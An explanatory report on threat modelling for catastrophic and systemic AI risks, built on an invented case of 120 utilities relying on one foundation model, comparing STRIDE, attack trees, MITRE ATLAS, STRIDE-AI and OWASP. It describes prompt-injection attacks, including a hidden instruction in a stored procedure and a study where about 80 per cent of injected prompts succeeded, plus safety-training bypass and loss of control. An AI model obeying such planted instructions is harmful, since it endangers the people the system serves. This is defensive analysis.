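# Threat modelling for catastrophic and systemic risks from AI

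## Threat modelling and the risks it is asked to cover

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how a system could cause or suffer harm before anything has gone wrong. It began in computer security, where engineers use it to find ways an attacker might break into software, and AI developers have since adopted it. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong, how it could happen, who would be harmed, and what would prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, similarly defines threat modelling for AI as finding a system's vulnerabilities and anticipating "how it could be exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm". Companies focus mainly on misuse, and numerous developers, including Meta and Anthropic, present threat modelling as a way to anticipate misuse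 of their models.

Practitioners usually organise threat modelling around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and was that enough? The team first describes the system, including its parts, its users, the data that flows in and out, and whatever else relies on it. The team then uses this description to identify paths to harm, and for each path either adds a safeguard or decides to accept the risk. Afterwards, it checks whether the safeguards work and whether the description still matches the system. The team can only find failures in what it has described, so if the description covers only one company's product, even a diligent team will miss a failure that spans a hundred companies' products.

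### Two hundred utilities

In an invented case, 200 electricity and water utilities use an AI assistant that advises control-room staff on alarms, and the staff decide what to do. The assistant runs on one of three foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which companies build many different products. Of the 200 utilities, 120 use model A through four vendors, 50 use model B and 30 use model C. Model A is therefore used in 60 per cent of the control rooms, and quite possibly nobody knows this, because each vendor sees only its own customers, 30 on average, and each utility sees only its own contract.

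The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, such as the wrong advice about a pressure alarm in this case. Harm is the damage itself, such as an injury, a contaminated water supply or a district without power. A threat is a particular route from the hazard to the harm. For example, a cold spell produces a pattern of alarms that model A misreads, the assistant recommends leaving a valve open, and a tired operator agrees. Security engineers often reserve "threat" for a hostile actor, but analysing systemic risks requires the wider sense because harm can occur without anyone intending it, as in this example.

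Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines the two. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that 10,000 homes lose power and a yearly chance of 1 in 10 that 100 homes lose power both give an expected ten homes a year, though few planners would treat them alike. Among the 200 utilities, severity depends heavily on how many control rooms receive bad advice in the same hour, which an engineer in one control room cannot judge.

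### Where the concern came from

In 2021 the Stanford University researchers who coined the term "foundation model" described two ways advanced versions of these models might contribute to a catastrophe. One begins with a robustness failure, in which a system behaves wrongly because inputs or conditions differ from those its developers built and tested it for. All kinds of software fail this way, but companies adapt a single foundation model to many jobs, and it carries the same learned statistical associations into all of them. An input that exposes a faulty association in one job could therefore expose it in the others.

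If several critical functions run on the same model, they could all fail at once. So could their failsafes, if those use the model too. The Stanford researchers' examples were weapons firing unintentionally, accidental destruction of energy or farming capacity, and a sudden fall in living standards where much of the economy had come to depend on the model.

Their other route concerns goals. An organisation that wants something hard to measure will often optimise something easy to measure instead, and the results can differ from what it wanted. The usual example at the time was recommender systems that maximise engagement, with polarisation and media addiction as side effects. The researchers feared that institutions would use foundation models to pursue profit or GDP in the same way, since one adaptable model can work on the many smaller problems that such a measure depends on.

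The researchers argued that failures could correlate in principle, but did not measure how often this happens. There is reason to expect the link to weaken in practice, because a vendor that retrains model A on its own alarm records, or keeps an older alarm system running beside it, changes what a shared fault can do. Whether four vendors' changes are enough to make 120 control rooms fail separately is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one fault to the next.

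The same researchers gave three reasons why even "What are we building?" is hard to answer for a foundation model. No list of current and planned applications covers all the uses people will find. New abilities appear as developers make models larger. And within one application, small changes in wording can greatly affect performance. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, became much better at addition when the numbers contained commas. Models have improved greatly since then, but their skills remain uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

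### Factors that could make the consequences catastrophic

An argument of this kind gives a company little to check. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then writing its AI Risk Management Framework, a body of voluntary guidance that it released in January 2023. The framework prompted its users to consider risks to society, but it treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed instructions. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to supply the detail. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, which they revised in February 2023, took an existing NIST scale for rating impacts and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

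- Correlated robustness failures across high-stakes domains such as critical infrastructure or essential services. This is the Stanford concern, and Barrett and colleagues cite it.
- Correlated bias across large numbers of people, or across a large fraction of a population.
- Many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the one the developer intended. Recursive improvement belongs here too, in the form of a system that improves the algorithms or architecture of cutting-edge AI, for instance by generating code.
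- Large harms from mis-specified goals, such as an over-simplified or short-term metric that stands in for a long-term outcome.

Each factor describes a potential failure, so a system counts if it could fail in that way, even if no one can say how probable that is. The list therefore addresses severity but not likelihood. It also rests on expert judgement. Barrett and colleagues drew their ideas from submissions to NIST, the literature and colleagues, then asked reviewers and test users whether the guidance was clear and workable. They did not derive the factors from incident statistics. The list therefore works well as a set of prompts, but it is a poor basis for deciding which item deserves the most money.

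They also sorted AI systems into three groups: a few large general-purpose platforms, narrower products that build on a platform, and small stand-alone systems. The platforms have the substantial potential for systemic impact. The alarm assistant is a narrow product, but it inherits the faults of model A, which is a platform, and so do the assistants that the other three vendors sell. A vendor that considered only the assistant's purpose could easily rate its potential for systemic impact too low.

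### How a systemic risk builds up

In a footnote, Barrett and colleagues classify systemic risks by how the harm develops. They credit the types to 2022 work by Mallah and by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The examples below are invented and come from the utilities case.

| Type of risk | How the harm develops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up over time to a major one | The assistant ranks real faults slightly too low, and each utility puts off a little maintenance every week until worn equipment is common everywhere. |
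| Accrued | An unlikely, high-impact event becomes a significant probability over the medium term | Advice that blacks out a city has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any one year, and the assistant stays in service for ten years. |
| Correlation | Harm emerges from correlated decisions across many users or copies, though tests of the system look good | One rare alarm pattern draws the same wrong advice from model A in dozens of control rooms within an hour. |
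| Latent | Harm is absent at release and appears with new conditions, new uses or new capabilities | The assistant performs well until thousands of households install batteries, which produce alarm sequences it has never met. |
| Compounding | Harm appears only when other problems or unexpected conditions occur as well | Bad advice does no damage on an ordinary day, but a storm has cut the telephone line to the engineer who would have caught it. |
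| Adversarial | Someone searches for inputs that make the system cause harm | An attacker feeds in false sensor readings, tuned until the assistant recommends shutting down a healthy pump. |

Accumulated risk is easy to confuse with accrued risk. Risk accumulates when some harm occurs every week and the total grows. Accrued risk is the chance that an event happens at least once over a period, which rises as the period gets longer, even though nothing may happen for years. If the years are independent, a 1 per cent yearly chance becomes 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 per cent, over ten years. An annual review that looked only at the next twelve months would report 1 per cent every time.

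Correlation risk is difficult for ordinary quality control to handle. Suppose model A gives good advice on 99.9 per cent of alarms. The remaining errors could be spread across different days and places, or they could all occur during one cold spell. The error rate is the same in both cases, but they require very different preparations.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the types of risk overlap. An attacker who discovers the pump trick at one utility can try it at the other 119 that depend on model A, so the risk is both adversarial and correlated. Security teams know adversarial risk best, since methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of kinds of attack, are designed to find it, but the other five types can arise without an attacker.

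### What the Berkeley profile kept

The Berkeley group later wrote a fuller standard for developers of the largest models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) published version 1.1 of the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* in January. A profile here is a set of practices that adapts a general framework to one kind of technology. Its significant, severe or catastrophic harm factors still include correlated robustness failures, correlated bias and high-impact misuse. It adds discrimination to the bias factor and names cyber weapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as examples of misuse. The executive summary also lists damage to societal trust or democratic processes, a capability to manipulate or deceive people, and loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world.

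Mis-specified objectives appear separately, among the risks that developers should track even if they cannot yet measure them. The summary lists a selection of harm factors, and recursive improvement is not among them.

CITRIS, in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, called version 1.1 the first annual update of the profile. No second update seems to have followed. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that a separate profile for AI agents, meaning systems that act with a good deal of autonomy, appeared in February 2026. Several of the same researchers wrote it because they thought guidance centred on models does not adequately address the risks of agents. Version 1.1 is still the one to use for a foundation model behind an alarm assistant.

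### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues sorts the risks of general-purpose AI more simply, into three classes. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks cover disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, including people's tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny.

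Each class has an example in the control rooms. False sensor readings from an attacker are malicious use, and model A's error in a cold spell is a malfunction. If operators gradually lose the skill to judge an alarm without the assistant, that is a systemic risk in the report's sense. The classes sort risks by origin, not size, so a malfunction that reaches 120 utilities in one night is in the same class as one that reaches a single utility.

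The term "systemic risk" therefore needs care, because it is used in three ways. The broad meaning is a risk of harm to a whole society, economy or sector that arises from widespread use or interdependence, which includes the shared failure of model A. Bengio and colleagues' glossary uses the term more narrowly, for risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures rather than directly from AI capabilities. The European Union's AI Act instead defines it as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harmful effects that can spread at scale. The number of utilities that depend on model A therefore matters under the Act too, but their shared failure would meet the definition only if the risk were specific to high-impact capabilities.

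The three classes also deliberately omit bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition of the report covered. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves those subjects to other assessments. A team that used the 2026 classes as a checklist would not be prompted to look for correlated bias, which both Berkeley lists include. For example, if the assistant consistently gave less urgency to alarms from poorer districts, where sensors are older and send patchier data, repairs there would start later in every city where the utility relies on model A.

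## What security threat models find and what they miss

A utility that wanted to examine the alarm assistant before installing it would probably start with STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security flaws in the design of software. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines them roughly as follows:

- Spoofing: making false claims about identity.
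- Tampering: changing data without permission.
- Repudiation: doing something and then denying it.
- Information disclosure: leaking sensitive data to people who should not have it.
- Denial of service: crashing or overloading a system so that others cannot use it.
- Elevation of privilege: manipulating a system to gain powers the user was never given.

In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues pair each threat with a property that guards against it, such as authentication against spoofing and integrity against tampering. If every part of a design keeps its properties, a team can argue that the design is secure, though Hernan and colleagues admit that nobody can prove it.

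### STRIDE in one control room

The team begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system and where it is stored. The diagram's elements are processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), the data flows between them, and interactors (people and outside systems at the edges). In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack describes interactors as outside the team's control and says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

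Suppose the diagram for one utility has two processes: the assistant, and a records tool that engineers use to edit operating procedures and read past advice. One data store holds the procedures and another holds the log of advice. The four interactors are the control system that sends alarms, the operator, the engineer, and model A, which runs on its supplier's computers. Ten data flows connect these elements. A first draft could easily leave out the engineer, since the assistant exists to advise operators. Hernan and colleagues recommend checking that every data store has someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. With this check, the team would notice that a person can edit the procedures the assistant relies on.

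Next the team marks trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system with different privileges. One boundary here surrounds the two processes and the two stores, and six of the ten flows cross it.

The team then goes through the elements one at a time. Processes are open to all six kinds of threat. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation. A log is also open to repudiation, because deleting a record makes a denial easier. That gives 57 questions: 12 about the processes, 30 about the flows, 6 about the stores, 8 about the interactors and 1 extra about the log. Many will turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and dismisses many as not meaningful. The long list is still useful because most engineers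 can work through a checklist, whereas Shostack found that telling engineers to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them.

Five of the 57 questions might produce these threats:

| Kind of threat | Element | What could happen | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model A | A counterfeit server answers in place of model A. | Check the server's certificate. |
| Tampering | Alarm readings | An attacker alters sensor readings until the assistant recommends shutting down a healthy pump. | Sign the readings and compare them with a separate gauge. |
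| Tampering | Stored procedures | Someone with a stolen password hides an instruction in a procedure, and model A obeys it. | Require a second engineer to approve each edit. |
| Information disclosure | Requests to model A | An eavesdropper learns which pumps are already out of service. | Encrypt the requests. |
| Denial of service | The assistant | Thousands of false alarms slow the assistant down during a real emergency. | Limit the rate of requests and keep the old alarm panel running. |

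STRIDE has no rule for ranking the threats it finds. People at Microsoft once added a scoring technique called DREAD, but Shostack criticised it for producing numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation. The utility's team might simply rank the sensor readings first, because outdoor sensors are easy to reach, and the counterfeit server last, because a routine certificate check deals with it.

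Shostack lists four options for mitigation, in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard safeguard, invent a new one with caution, or accept the risk. Preventing the assistant from ever operating a valve itself would be a redesign, while encryption is a standard safeguard. Finally, the team checks that the diagram still matches the finished software and that every threat has been addressed.

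The utility could do all of this well and still have an assistant that misreads a cold spell. Because model A is an interactor, the team asks whether an answer came from model A and whether its supplier could deny having sent it. For the data flow, the team asks whether anyone altered the answer on the way. The procedure does not prompt the team to ask whether a genuine, unaltered answer is correct. Redrawing model A as a process would add four questions, but none would address this. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data being changed only in appropriate ways by appropriate people, and a wrong answer from a model no one has tampered with does not violate that.

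### Attack trees and MITRE ATLAS

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and works back to the ways of achieving it. An OR node succeeds if any of its branches does, and an AND node needs all of them to succeed. Portland State University's course page *Threat Modeling* gives the example of stealing customers' personal data, either by exploiting a flaw in a search box or by taking over a developer's account, with steps under each.

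For the utility, the unwanted result could be that the assistant recommends shutting down a healthy pump. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance in a year of reaching a sensor's radio link, and then a 50 per cent chance of finding readings that mislead the model. That route has a 5 per cent chance of success. Another route is to steal an engineer's password (20 per cent) and then get an edit past the second engineer (10 per cent), which has a 2 per cent chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9 per cent. Fault trees apply the same logic to unintended breakdowns.

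Analysts can also use ready-made trees to check for threats they have overlooked. Hernan and colleagues describe a sales-reporting system whose analysts had considered tampering at length but overlooked the possibility of sending a valid message twice, until a question from a ready-made tree raised it. At the utility, an attacker could similarly record yesterday's readings and replay them to conceal a fall in pressure. The readings need time stamps as well as signatures, because a replayed reading would still carry a valid signature.

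MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases updates monthly, and that a recent joint project with companies contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A team can use the catalogue to fill in the branches of an attack tree, or to check whether a threat it has imagined has already happened.

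### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani published the first STRIDE-AI in 2021. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adding the assets of a machine-learning project to the diagram, from data collection through training to deployment. The analyst considers how each kind of asset could fail, then derives threats from the security properties that the failure would violate. At the utility, the old alarm records on which a vendor retrains model A would become a separate asset, whereas a diagram of the finished assistant would probably leave them out.

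*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) instead adapts the STRIDE categories, and does not cite the earlier method. Tampering becomes poisoning of the training data or the model. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model repeatedly. Elevation of privilege becomes bypassing the model's safety training. The analyst maps the data flows, applies the adapted categories at each trust boundary, builds attack trees, and chooses mitigations according to a risk score. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low.

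They tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It was built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The analysis identified indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions, like the hidden line in the utility's procedure, in text that the model will read. They then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and about 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from the retrieved documents and marked the emails as data, the success rate fell to 15 per cent and the risk score fell from 20 to 10. The method clearly led them to a real weakness, but the size of the improvement is less certain because they tested only one chatbot in a sandbox and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new defences.

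### Three AI-aware methods in one firm

In a broader comparison, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods that suited systems built on generative AI. The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE-based lists to data, models, environments and processes. ADMIn organises attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI adds assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram, and its software suggests threats from ATLAS and other sources.

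The researchers applied all three to a working product from a small or medium-sized firm, which reads customers' emails and attachments and then writes market reports for them. The product's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The analysis covered only the four processes that use generative AI and the flows in and out of them.

To measure coverage, the researchers compared the threats each method found with the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on large language models. The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists many developers use as checklists. Nine of the ten categories applied to the product. All three methods found threats in sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption, in which an attacker exhausts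 the system's computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also found prompt injection, which the AI-as-a-Service framework missed, so they each covered four of the nine categories.

None of the methods found any threats in the other five:

- Supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised model or library from an outside supplier.
- Improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it.
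- Excessive agency, where the model has more power to act than is safe.
- System prompt leakage, where the model reveals its hidden instructions.
- Misinformation, meaning false output that people may rely on.

These are ordinary risks for a firm that buys its model from an outside supplier and sends the output to customers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues observe that none of the three methods had a threat catalogue and diagram symbols for supply-chain elements such as third-party libraries. This is a little surprising for ThreatFinderAI, because ATLAS covers the subject, and it suggests that an analysis can miss a threat even when a catalogue includes it. The *AI Supply Chain Compromise* entry in D3FEND, a MITRE database that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists hardware, data, software and the model itself as ways an attacker can get in.

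The researchers also surveyed seven members of the firm's development team, who rated the methods on seven dimensions. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every dimension, probably helped by its software. Every method got its lowest ratings for socio-technical threats, which involve people as well as software. The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and leaks, and one said the team would not have caught the leaks on its own. To use any of the methods regularly, they wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their existing ticketing system.

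This is a single case, and the seven developers judged the methods from a written report without applying them. The researchers left a category blank whenever the match was unclear, which may have understated coverage. The absence of supply-chain threats is the more convincing result because it has an obvious cause in the methods.

OWASP has since published a revised list, on 4 August 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026), drawing on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). SC Media reports that excessive agency is now third and supply-chain risk fourth. All three methods in the study therefore missed two of the current top four risks.

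### Why the societal risks drop out

None of these methods would lead a team directly to the Berkeley researchers' factors, such as correlated failure or correlated bias. Four plausible explanations are that the methods examine one system, assume an adversary, count harm to the owner's assets, and score threats one at a time. All four describe ordinary practice, but the methods allow teams to go beyond these limits.

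In practice, threat models nearly always cover one product or part of one. Shostack explains that Microsoft often asked each group of developers to model its own feature. But he notes that people also use the term "threat modelling" for analyses of whole industrial sectors, and Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when someone connects systems. A regulator could draw all 200 utilities in one data-flow diagram, but it would have to record separately how many control rooms depend on each model, because the standard symbols have no place for a number. Hernan and colleagues also recommend merging similar elements that lie within one trust boundary. A vendor that followed this advice might draw a single box for the connections to its 30 customers, and the diagram would then omit the number of customers, which is the figure that matters most for a shared failure.

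The assumption of an adversary is strongest in ATLAS, whose entries typically begin with what adversaries may do. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's list is broader. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies whatever causes the model to malfunction, including a badly worded but innocent prompt or a poorly performing model. The cold-spell error would fall under this entry if the assistant could open valves itself, but it only advises, so a team would have to consider the error under the list's misinformation entry.

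Teams that assume an attacker also think differently about rare events. Hernan and colleagues point out that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random still matters in security, because an attacker can arrange the right conditions. Widespread use can also make rare events happen more often, even without an attacker. If 120 control rooms each handle 500 alarms a day, model A processes 60,000 a day, and a one-in-a-million alarm pattern turns up about every 17 days, compared with less than once every five years at a single utility.

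Some of the societal risks involve no malfunction either. The assistant could rank alarms from poorer districts too low without violating any security property, so a security analyst would have nothing to report. The same is true if the vendor has tuned the assistant to reduce the number of alarms when the utility wants fewer accidents, or if an AI system helps to build its successor.

ATLAS covers harm to people other than the system's owner. MITRE D3FEND's *External Harms* includes damage to an organisation, its users or the general public, and MITRE D3FEND's *Societal Harm* includes harm to vulnerable groups. The only example in the latter is exposing children to vulgar content, a far smaller harm than a regional blackout. Other parts of the literature are narrower. MITRE D3FEND's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes the damage from a degraded model as the victim organisation's wasted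 time and money. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) covers 198 works on attacks and defences but excludes safety and ethics concerns. The 2026 STRIDE-AI gives its highest impact score, 5, to outcomes such as a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the model's safeguards, so one leak of customer records could score as high as a simultaneous failure at 120 utilities.

Scoring threats separately is common too. In the published threat model for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, *Impact (AML.TA0011)* gives each threat its own mitigations and remaining risk. Hernan and colleagues recognise that one threat can lead to another but advise readers not to get too caught up in the consequences. Attack trees are an exception, since an AND node combines several steps. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) also connected ATLAS techniques into an attack flow for OpenClaw,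 which revealed the chokepoint techniques that attackers rely on.

These combinations cover only a single attack on a single target. Suppose each of the 120 utilities rates a malicious update 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Each records a score of 8, which is medium, but none records that the same update would reach all 120. Bayesian networks can represent this dependence. FAIR, which estimates losses in money, replaces the 1-to-5 scales with quantities.

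### What the methods do well, and how to extend them

It would be unfair to blame STRIDE for failing at a task it was not designed for. Shostack says explicitly that he does not claim it applies universally. Its categories reflect the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace them.

Security methods also find attacks that could set off a shared failure. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes attackers who publish a legitimate AI component, wait until people have adopted it, then release a malicious update. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Artifacts* adds that a malicious model or dataset in a shared store may affect many systems that draw on it. If all four vendors used the same free component to prepare alarms for model A, one bad update could reach 120 control rooms. A team at any of the utilities could find this threat with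 ATLAS and insist on testing updates before installing them. The tests might also catch an update that the developers had broken by accident. Attackers have already targeted this sector. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, includes new entries for campaigns against American water utilities.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose extensions that would close part of the gap. They would add supply-chain elements to the diagrams and threat catalogues, perhaps using software to extract them from lists of a product's components. Analysts would also trace where flawed output could travel, who is responsible for checking it, and where people might rely on it too much. Shostack already called modelling people an open problem in 2008, so progress on this may be slow. With these extensions, the alarm assistant's threat model would include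 the tired operator as a point of failure. The team could also ask what else well-meaning operators might use the assistant for.

With these additions, a single utility would know that it depends on model A and on an operator's judgement at three in the morning, but it would still need the vendors' pooled customer lists to find the other 119. For harms that involve no attacker, safety engineers use methods such as STPA to examine how control of a system can become unsafe.

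The table rates the methods as their publishers define them, without the proposed extensions. "Partly" means a method covers some causes of the risk, usually deliberate ones, or covers it only within one system. The STRIDE-AI column refers to the 2026 version.

| Risk | STRIDE | Attack trees | MITRE ATLAS | STRIDE-AI | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on one AI system | Partly | Captures | Captures | Captures | Captures |
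| Correlated robustness failure | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Correlated bias | Omits | Omits | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unintended high-impact use or misuse | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Mis-specified goals | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Compounding harm | Omits | Partly | Partly | Partly | Omits |
| Recursive self-improvement | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |

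## Deciding which harms are in scope

The scope of a threat model is the set of harms a team agrees to look for. A method such as STRIDE sets much of the scope in advance by focusing on one system, its security properties and its owner's losses. A team that wants to cover harm to a whole society has to set the scope itself. It must decide whose harm counts, how large the harm must be, over what period to add it up, whether it must come from a single event, and whose actions must have caused it. The team excludes any harm that fails one of these tests before estimating how likely it is.

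Two invented cases, both from the 120 utilities that depend on model A, show how much these choices matter.

In the slow case, the assistant ranks alarms from poorer districts, where about 4 million people live, slightly too low. Repair crews arrive a little later, so burst mains flood more cellars, and power cuts last longer for people who rely on medical equipment at home. The delays add $120 million a year in property damage, an average of $30 per person. They also cause six more deaths a year, with no more than one from any single delay.

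In the sudden case, model A misreads the same alarm pattern in 40 control rooms on one freezing night, and the operators follow its advice. Power fails in 40 districts, 60 people die, and property damage totals $300 million.

By the end of its ninth year, the slow case has caused 54 deaths and $1.08 billion of damage. It has killed almost as many people as the sudden case and cost more than three times as much.

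### What each choice leaves out

Barrett and colleagues include harm to other organisations, individuals, groups and the nation, as well as to a company's own operations, assets, reputation and staff morale. They point out that harm to society can also hurt the company through lost sales or legal liability. This gives a company that cares only about harm to itself more reason to look for the sudden case than the slow one, because a householder with a flooded cellar is unlikely to trace it to how an alarm was ranked. Groups need their own entry on the list because the bias is visible only when someone compares repair times between districts.

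A minimum size keeps the list of harms manageable, but whether a harm meets it depends on the period reviewed and on who is counting. The slow case causes six deaths a year across 120 utilities. With a threshold of 50 deaths, every annual review would exclude it, while a nine-year review would count 54 deaths and include it. No single utility would see a pattern, because each would have one death every 20 years on average.

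Barrett and colleagues recommend assessing risks for each stage of a system's life, then revisiting them at the next milestone or within a year, whichever comes first. For high-stakes or general-purpose systems, they suggest checking whether any answer would change over a longer period. They also recommend that the team list in advance the events that should trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful AI arriving sooner than expected.

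If the harm must come from a single event, the slow case is out of scope regardless of the period. The sudden case could also be disputed, because one side could describe it as a single error in a single model and the other as 40 outages with an average of 1.5 deaths each.

Attribution is difficult because the developer of model A, the vendor, the utility and the operator all contributed to the harm. A definition limited to harm a model causes directly could exclude both cases, since people acted on the advice. A definition that covers any contribution to harm would include both, but it would make the developer responsible for repair times it cannot observe.

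### A scale for rating impact

Barrett and colleagues adapted their scale from NIST Special Publication 800-30, a guide to assessing risks to information systems. They widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and placed their catastrophic-risk factors under the High level. The definitions below are abridged, and the examples are invented.

| Level | Effect on organisations, individuals or society | Example from the utilities |
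|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible. | The assistant repeats a harmless alarm, and the operator dismisses it. |
| Low | Limited. An organisation performs its primary functions noticeably less well, or people suffer minor harm. | A crew goes to the wrong pump, and one street has low water pressure for an afternoon. |
| Moderate | Serious. An organisation performs its primary functions much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm that does not threaten life. | Bad advice lets contaminated water through, and 30 people fall ill and recover. |
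| High | Severe or catastrophic. An organisation cannot perform a primary function, suffers major loss or damage, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries. | One utility cannot supply a district for two days, and a patient at home dies. |
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects. | Forty districts lose power on the same night, and 60 people die. |

The sudden case therefore rates Very high. The scale measures potential impact, so the assistant should get that rating before any such night has occurred, however small the chance of one. In the slow case, a typical late repair would rate only Low. But the factors under High include potential for correlated bias across large numbers of people, so an analyst who considers all 4 million residents should rate the assistant's bias at least High.

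The scale distinguishes small harms better than large ones. On a plain reading, one death is enough for High, while 60 deaths and 60,000 deaths could both be Very high. A team that needs to compare disasters would do better with numerical estimates, which Barrett and colleagues allow as an alternative. They also thought the wording of Moderate was too similar to that of High and recommended that NIST change it.

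Their instructions for choosing scenarios matter as much as the scale. Teams should consider novel or extreme "Black Swan" events as well as the likeliest scenarios. They should not ignore a scenario because they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if the impact could be severe. A team can keep such a scenario in its risk register, a running list of identified risks. The utilities may not know how often 40 control rooms will meet the same misread pattern, but they can keep the entry in the register and leave its probability blank.

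In-depth assessments could become expensive if every company did them for every product. Barrett and colleagues aim the guidance at potentially high-risk systems and suggest that organisations turn it into a short set of triage questions, so that only those systems receive a full assessment.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which here runs from model A's developer through the vendors to the utilities. The definition sets no minimum number of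 deaths and does not require a single event.

If the utilities were in the EU, both cases would fit most of this definition. The outage harms public safety, and the bias plausibly affects the right to non-discrimination. The link to high-impact capabilities is harder to establish, because a much weaker model could also rank alarms unfairly or misread a cold spell, and it would do just as much damage if 120 utilities relied on it. The developer could argue that the risk comes from the model's popularity, though a regulator could reply that utilities chose model A because it was capable.

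Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These four risks do not include either utility case.

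Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code describes characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including dependence on a model's capabilities or reach, high speed, compounding or cascading effects, harm that is difficult to reverse, and the ability of a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage. The outage has several of these characteristics. The bias depends on reach but develops slowly, so a developer could more easily leave it out. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Signatories therefore have considerable freedom in which risks they add to the four named ones and how they analyse them.

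### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in total, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Summaries often give the threshold as 50 deaths, which leaves out serious injuries. The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, so they need not be its only cause. These details come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text from an archive of AI legislation.

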